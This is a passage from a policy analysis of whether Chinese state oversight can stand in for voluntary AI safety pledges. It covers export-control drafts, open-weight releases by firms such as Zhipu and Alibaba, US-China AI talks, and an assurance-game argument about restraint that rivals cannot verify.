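The draft's provisions on hacking are the strongest reason to call it a safety rule. It would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. The commerce ministry justifies the controls on malicious-code technology by the danger that non-state or hostile groups could obtain it and harm both China and humanity. This is much closer to the concerns of the Seoul pledges than anything in the filing tests.

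The importance of the hacking provisions depends on whether they cover general-purpose models. If they do, a new model as good at writing exploits as GLM-5.3 might be illegal to publish, and China would have a firmer rule against dangerous releases than any of its companies' pledges. But almost every capable model can write some malicious code, so a literal reading would prohibit most of the open releases that the ministry promises to approve quickly. The ministry more likely means specialised tools and methods, though it would then be difficult to decide whether the provisions cover a model trained mainly for attacks.

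The draft export controls would not cover GLM-5.3 itself, because they exempt public technology. The model was already available to download, as EconoTimes reported in *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

MiniMax M4 would be a better test because it has 2.74 trillion parameters, which is above the limit, and MiniMax has promised to publish the weights after its safety tests. The draft might also help explain why MiniMax offered the model's restricted hacking abilities only to research institutions in China, since sharing a tool for finding software flaws with foreigners could soon require a licence. MiniMax isn't known to have given this as its reason.

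The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the ministries may change the criteria in the final catalogue. The commerce ministry says it will remove technologies that are no longer advanced, which makes more sense for protecting an industrial lead than for preventing misuse.

### What officials have done outside the written rules

Chinese officials can also influence companies through meetings and informal guidance, which leave much less evidence than published rules. The best-documented case is the consultation before the export draft. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the commerce ministry consulted companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The aim was to keep important technology from moving overseas or into Western ownership.

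The talks began in June and covered both open and closed models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. AsiaOne, citing Reuters, adds that officials discussed limiting foreign access to unreleased models.

The October draft was far milder than the strictest of these options, and the companies seem to have influenced it somewhat. Two lawyers who took part told 玉渊谭天 that officials kept adjusting the technical criteria as the industry developed, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. This was ordinary bargaining over a rule, and it doesn't show that officials ordered anyone to withhold a particular model.

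The release record doesn't show such an order either. Zhipu and Alibaba were both in the talks. Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights in August, possibly under official pressure, but it attributed the delay to the model's hacking ability and still published the weights. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max's weights on 3 August, less than two weeks after the press reported on the talks. If officials had privately told the companies to withhold the weights of their largest models, Alibaba either didn't receive the instruction or didn't follow it.

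In the clearest intervention, Chinese authorities used formal powers to reverse the sale of a company. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI agent developer that had moved from China to Singapore, for at least $2 billion. Chinese agencies opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the deal, as 荣 recounts. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The authorities could undo the sale because there was a buyer, a contract and a company to return, none of which exists once the public has downloaded a model's weights.

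## Whether state oversight can replace agreements between companies

The Chinese government could probably stop DeepSeek from publishing a model's weights, and the same order could bind every other Chinese developer, including those that signed no pledge. This power is the basis for the claim that state oversight restrains releases as well as an agreement between companies would. If the claim is right, Zhipu's missing framework and the vague wording of the Chinese pledges matter much less than they seem to.

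An agreement does two things. It commits each company to withhold a dangerous model, and it tells each company that its competitors have made the same commitment. A government would have to do both to replace it, which gives four tests:

1. Does the state address the same severe risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control?
2. Can it stop a release?
3. Does it use that power?
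4. Can foreign companies verify its restraint and rely on it?

A government could pass the first three tests but fail the fourth. Dangerous Chinese weights would then stay private, which would be good for everyone, but an American company that didn't know this would have no more reason than before to hold back its own models.

### What a government can do that a pledge can't

A ministry could order DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot to withhold any model that helps people make pathogens. If the companies relied on an agreement instead and Moonshot refused to join, downloads of its models would undo most of the benefit, and the other four could do little except complain.

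A ministry can also punish companies that defy it. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that, in the summer's talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, officials raised the ideas of making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. Neither idea concerned misuse of a model, but a company that may need Beijing's approval for its investors and exports will probably listen when an official asks it to delay a release.

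A state can act quickly, as the US government did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, after new safeguards were in place.

This worked because Anthropic hosted the models. If it had published the weights, it could not have switched the models off. Beijing likewise loses its power over an open model once the developer uploads it, so officials have to know about a dangerous model and decide what to do before then.

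### Why Beijing has favoured open models

Officials also have to want to stop a release, and they have several reasons not to. Webster, a Stanford researcher who edits the DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, points out that R1 surprised foreigners, and probably many officials in Beijing, by showing that China was less far behind than they believed. Alibaba's Qwen models then put Chinese technology into products around the world. People who build on these models might think better of China or buy Chinese cloud services. Cheap open models also threaten the high prices that American companies charge, which must appeal to a government that resents American chip controls.

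CNAS describes some of the same effects as a threat. Its *Red Lines* report argues that widespread use of Chinese models creates dependencies that give the Communist Party leverage abroad, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". CNAS infers much of this from its belief that the party-state erases the boundaries between government, military and private business. The release record does not fit this view neatly. Alibaba has closed, opened and again closed its best models with no public sign of a government instruction, and companies bargained with officials over the export draft.

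But the argument about dependency holds even if Beijing gives no orders. If China gains influence from open releases that it did nothing to arrange, then stopping one means losing some of that influence, and officials will want a strong reason to do so.

Xi Jinping endorsed both openness and control in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He called for countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks some observers misread the speech as committing China to open weights whatever the risks. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed, and it covers much more than weights. Xi also offered four "views" on AI development, calling for openness in the first and for risk awareness and "security and controllability" in the second.

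Xi closed his speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who notes that "control" here covers more than AI going rogue, though Webster is confident that Xi would want to avoid that too. Webster concludes that the government wants both development and security and hasn't yet decided how to balance them. This seems the fairest reading, and it means that a company with a dangerous model couldn't learn from the speech whether to publish it.

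Webster also concludes that officials can't have regarded the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since Beijing could have stopped the releases and didn't. That follows only if officials had examined the models' risks. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, no known rule required it to give the government any test results on cyberattacks or pathogens, so Beijing may have let the release go ahead only because nobody had asked about those risks. The inference is stronger for Kimi K3, because by July the commerce ministry had spent weeks discussing limits on the most advanced models, including open ones.

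### What might change the policy

Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will restrict open models once dissidents can use them against the party. The models have some political discipline trained into them, and the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Even with that hardware, a dissident would have to pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance to reach large numbers of people on Chinese platforms.

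He takes cyberattacks more seriously. Chinese officials might not accept the open release of a model as capable as Mythos, which Anthropic restricted to trusted organisations because it is good at finding software flaws. Criminals could use such a model against Chinese systems, and if a Chinese model caused a catastrophe abroad, China might face recriminations like those over Covid. According to The Straits Times, officials were already deeply worried that the US government would use Mythos against China.

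Even so, Webster expects Beijing to act later than many people hope. China was vulnerable to foreign hackers before language models, and an attacker with a model also needs skill, computing power and a motive. The model makes a decisive difference only to an attacker who has all three and can't already carry out the attack with existing tools.

The third possible trigger is a proof of concept for a biological or chemical weapon, preferably in a laboratory, which might frighten China's leaders into acting. But they could require developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning open releases. Stronger refusals would protect people much less than a ban in the case of downloaded weights.

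Finally, Webster argues that China benefits from being behind. If its best open models are about six months behind the leading American ones, the Americans will probably run into new dangers first, and Beijing can watch and block the next Chinese release if necessary. Suppose an American company launches a model with a new hacking ability in January, and the first Chinese open model with the same ability is due in July. If criminals misuse the American model in March, Chinese officials have about four months to respond. But if the first misuse comes in August, the Chinese weights will already be public.

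This convincingly explains why officials feel safe, but it is less convincing as evidence that they are safe. Recent estimates of the lag in hacking ability range from about four to seven months, so the warning time may be shorter than Webster's figure. American companies may also keep an incident secret.

A more basic problem is that the leading American models are hosted, with filters and monitoring. Some misuse may be possible only with downloaded weights, and the first serious case could easily involve a Chinese model. China would then have no earlier case in another country to learn from.

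Shen quotes Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy at the University of California San Diego and expected a tougher response. Witzke said in July that as open models approach the risks of Mythos, China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find them too dangerous to release. He and Webster both think Beijing would act at some level of danger, and they differ mainly on how close models are to that level.

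Events over the next few weeks supported Webster's position. Kimi K3 and then GLM-5.3 were released with open weights, and GLM-5.3 was better at writing exploits than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks, but there is no public evidence that the state asked for the delay. Witzke could reply that GLM-5.3 was still less capable than Mythos, or that the October export draft was the start of the response he predicted.

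CNAS wants governments to judge models by what they can do, so it would object to any measure based on how far they trail Mythos. In its view, a six-month lag isn't reassuring if the model can already run a cyberattack on its own. Capability is the better standard for deciding on a release, and it is close to how a threshold in the Seoul pledges should work. However, CNAS wants the US government to apply this standard to Chinese models from outside. It doesn't show that Beijing applies the standard or would use the same thresholds.

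Webster ends by questioning the discussion itself, because asking why China hasn't restricted open models assumes that it was ever likely to. He compares this to American scholars who kept asking when a richer China would become a democracy, and suggests studying Chinese politics as it is. When judging whether state oversight can replace agreements between companies, that means giving more weight to what officials have done than to what they might do after a disaster.

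### Whether state and company rules work better together

In China, state oversight and agreements between companies overlap, so it may be wrong to treat one as a replacement for the other. CAICT, the state think tank behind the Chinese pledges, also asks the signatories for reports, and officials can later write rules based on what they learn.

Combining state oversight with agreements between companies could draw on developers' greater knowledge of their own models and a ministry's power to bind developers that refuse to cooperate. The Straits Times reports that Chinese legal experts proposed a system of this general kind at a roundtable in May 2026, and that an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. Under the proposal, basic open-source tools would need a simple filing, and more advanced technology would go through a security review. The most sensitive frontier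 models would either be barred from public release or be available only inside China.

DeepSeek's three levels for releasing weights resemble those tiers, and a regulator could build on them. DeepSeek would test and grade its models, and the state would check the grades and enforce the results. However, regulators would need fixed limits instead of DeepSeek's comparison with rival models, which shifts as those models change.

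Courts are another possible source of oversight. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, a Supreme People's Court opinion takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a provider is liable for harm only if it is at fault. Under the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care on developers and providers.

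A published pledge might help a court decide what a careful company would have done. If 17 firms promised to red-team their models before release and one skipped it, a claimant would have a decent argument. That argument would be much less certain to work against a company that only posted the weights of a model that somebody else then retrained and used to cause harm.

Combining state oversight with company agreements can also fail if each side relies on the other. Companies can put off writing their own limits because they expect the government to set them, while officials put off rules because the companies have promised to behave. China's position in 2026 looks similar. The Chinese pledges contain no promise to withhold a model, and the state has no binding test for severe misuse before an open release.

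Still, state oversight could more plausibly complement agreements between companies than replace them, since officials wouldn't have to find dangers that only the developer can see. But company commitments would then matter more, because the state would be enforcing whatever the companies had measured and written down.

### Why hidden restraint doesn't reassure a rival

Suppose an American company is deciding whether to hold back a risky model. If it holds back and its Chinese rivals do too, it gains *b*, the value of avoiding a dangerous race. If it holds back and they release, it loses *c* in customers and influence. If it releases, count its gain as zero. Let *p* be the chance, in the company's own estimate, that the rivals will hold back. Restraint is then worthwhile when

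*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*).

If the possible loss is three times the possible gain, the American company has to be more than 75% confident that its rivals will hold back before it holds back its own model. Suppose Beijing has privately forbidden every Chinese developer to release a comparable model. The true chance that they will hold back is close to 100%, but the American company does not know about the order and puts the chance at 40%, so it releases its model.

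Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Both sides would prefer mutual restraint, but neither trusts the other enough to achieve it. The model leaves out a company's own concern for public safety, which could justify holding back whatever its rivals did. But it shows why a government's restraint must be visible to replace an agreement between companies.

Part of that restraint is easy to verify, since anyone can check whether Alibaba has posted the weights of Qwen4-Max. But their absence doesn't show whether the state ordered Alibaba to withhold them, whether Alibaba will post them next month, or whether someone has privately given them to a security agency. The reason for withholding them matters because a rival can plan around a standing rule against dangerous releases, but not around a commercial decision that Alibaba could reverse tomorrow.

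Open release helps foreign evaluators, who could download GLM-5.2 and test it without China's permission. They can't do this with a model that a Chinese company has withheld. If Beijing blocked a dangerous model, outsiders would therefore find that case among the hardest to confirm, even though it would matter most.

China has no obvious institution to fill this gap. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the most likely candidate, the China AI Safety and Development Association, mainly represents China in international discussions and shows few signs of taking on domestic work such as testing models. Its leaders have credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

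Some of the association's members test models, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, though Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of the tests is sometimes hard to judge. An American official could reach well-connected experts through the association, but they might not be able to say what a ministry had decided about a particular model or promise that the decision would last.

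### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Governments could in principle provide a kind of assurance that companies can't. Each government can set binding rules for all its developers, demand their test results and share a summary with the other government without revealing one firm's secrets to its rivals. The two governments resumed talks on AI safety in 2026 but have agreed on very little of this.

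Trump and Xi agreed to the talks in Beijing in May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives Beijing as much reason to be careful about what it discloses as it gives Washington to attend.

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip export controls out of the discussion. This probably made the proposal easier to accept, but it left out the subject on which the two governments most distrust each other. Experts cited in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) saw more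 room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity.

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

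An incident channel would help with Webster's fast-follower strategy. If an American model behaved dangerously, Beijing might hear about it in time to examine the next Chinese release. But an agreement on open weights has to take effect before a company uploads them, and the channel is used only after something has gone wrong.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would make each country's results easier for the other to interpret, but they wouldn't oblige either country to reveal its results or stop a model that failed.

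The dialogue is also part of the two countries' trade talks, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). One advantage is that the same ministry drafted China's AI export controls and could tie a promise made in the talks to a licence at home. The danger is that either government could trade away a safety promise for a tariff cut, or suspend it in the next dispute over chips.

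Xi and Trump did not resolve their differences over AI rules when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said they did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That promise is worthwhile, but it does not affect whether DeepSeek may publish its model files.

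Some of the difficulty is on the American side too. A US government that rejects binding limits on its own companies can't offer Beijing the assurance it would want in return.

China has also promoted a wider forum. Ma reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". It could eventually host shared standards or publish test results. But its stated aims don't include inspecting companies or stopping releases, and without some power of that kind it would only add another set of principles to the many that already exist.

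### Amodei's condition for a pause

The missing assurance matters to at least one American company. In a post on 6 December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the US industry should pause AI development only as part of a global pause that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try". He also wants the pause to be verifiable, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026).

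Amodei thinks a pause could give researchers at least another year or two to work on safety. He considers a looser slowdown more realistic. In that scenario, democracies constrain China with security measures and export controls, while China limits its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party.

In the second half of that scenario, the Chinese state would restrain its companies without any agreement, so its oversight would serve as a substitute. This doesn't directly contradict Webster, who was writing about dissidents using open models, not every way AI might threaten the party. But Amodei evidently doesn't trust this restraint enough to recommend an American pause, and he also wants export controls.

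Chinese critics see Amodei as a competitor trying to hold China back. In a September essay, he called for a slowdown and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips, and China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Liu Wei, the Beijing academic whom Ma quotes, accused Amodei of applying zero-sum logic to a shared danger. Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips, but Amodei could still be right about verification. Anthropic has also accepted some restrictions without waiting for China, including a 14-day delay before it uses new models to help build their successors.

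His condition concerns a pause in development, which is much harder to check than a limit on open releases because training happens inside data centres and releases are public. Governments might therefore do better to start by limiting releases, but the exchange would be unequal. Anthropic already keeps its weights private, so a mutual promise not to publish dangerous ones would change little for it, while Chinese developers would give up one of their main ways of reaching foreign users. Beijing would probably ask for something in return, most obviously chips, which Bessent kept out of negotiations and Amodei wants to restrict further.

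### Verdicts on the four tests

To replace an agreement between companies, Chinese state oversight only has to work as well as one. The table compares it with the Seoul pledges, which are the nearest real example of such an agreement, though not a very demanding one.

| Test | Chinese state oversight | Seoul pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Same severe risks | In part | Yes, though each company sets its own thresholds |
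| Can stop a release | Yes, until the weights are public | Only the company itself can |
| Uses that power | No known case | Two delays fit the pledges, but neither company cited them |
| Foreign companies can verify and rely on it | No | In part, where a company publishes a framework |

State oversight covers severe risks only in part. Xi has spoken about loss of control, and the commerce ministry justified its October draft partly by the danger of AI that writes malicious software. But the filing tests that already bind companies mostly concern what a chatbot tells the Chinese public. No known binding rule requires developers to test a model for help with pathogens before uploading its weights. China may eventually pass a general AI law that requires this. Legal 500 notes that academics have written proposals, including a model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, but these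 don't bind companies.

The main strength of state oversight is that Beijing can reach every developer in China and has more ways to enforce an order than any industry agreement would. But it can't recall weights that are already public, or bind an American or French company that publishes a dangerous model of its own. An international agreement could cover such companies if they signed it.

The third test counts against replacing company agreements with state oversight. No public evidence shows that the Chinese government has stopped a developer from publishing model weights because of a severe risk. It may have done so privately, or no Chinese model may yet have been dangerous enough to justify it. Either explanation would make the record less damning, but neither is evidence that the state will act in future. A published refusal that named the type of danger would do more to change this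 assessment than further speeches about security.

Chinese state oversight clearly fails the fourth test. A foreign company can see that a model's weights haven't been released, but it can't see why, what the test results were or how long this will last. Beijing could announce which models it had reviewed for severe risks, which kinds of test it required and which releases it had refused, without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Foreign companies would still have to decide whether to believe the announcement, and they could judge this better if evaluators from both countries had tested some of the same models before release.
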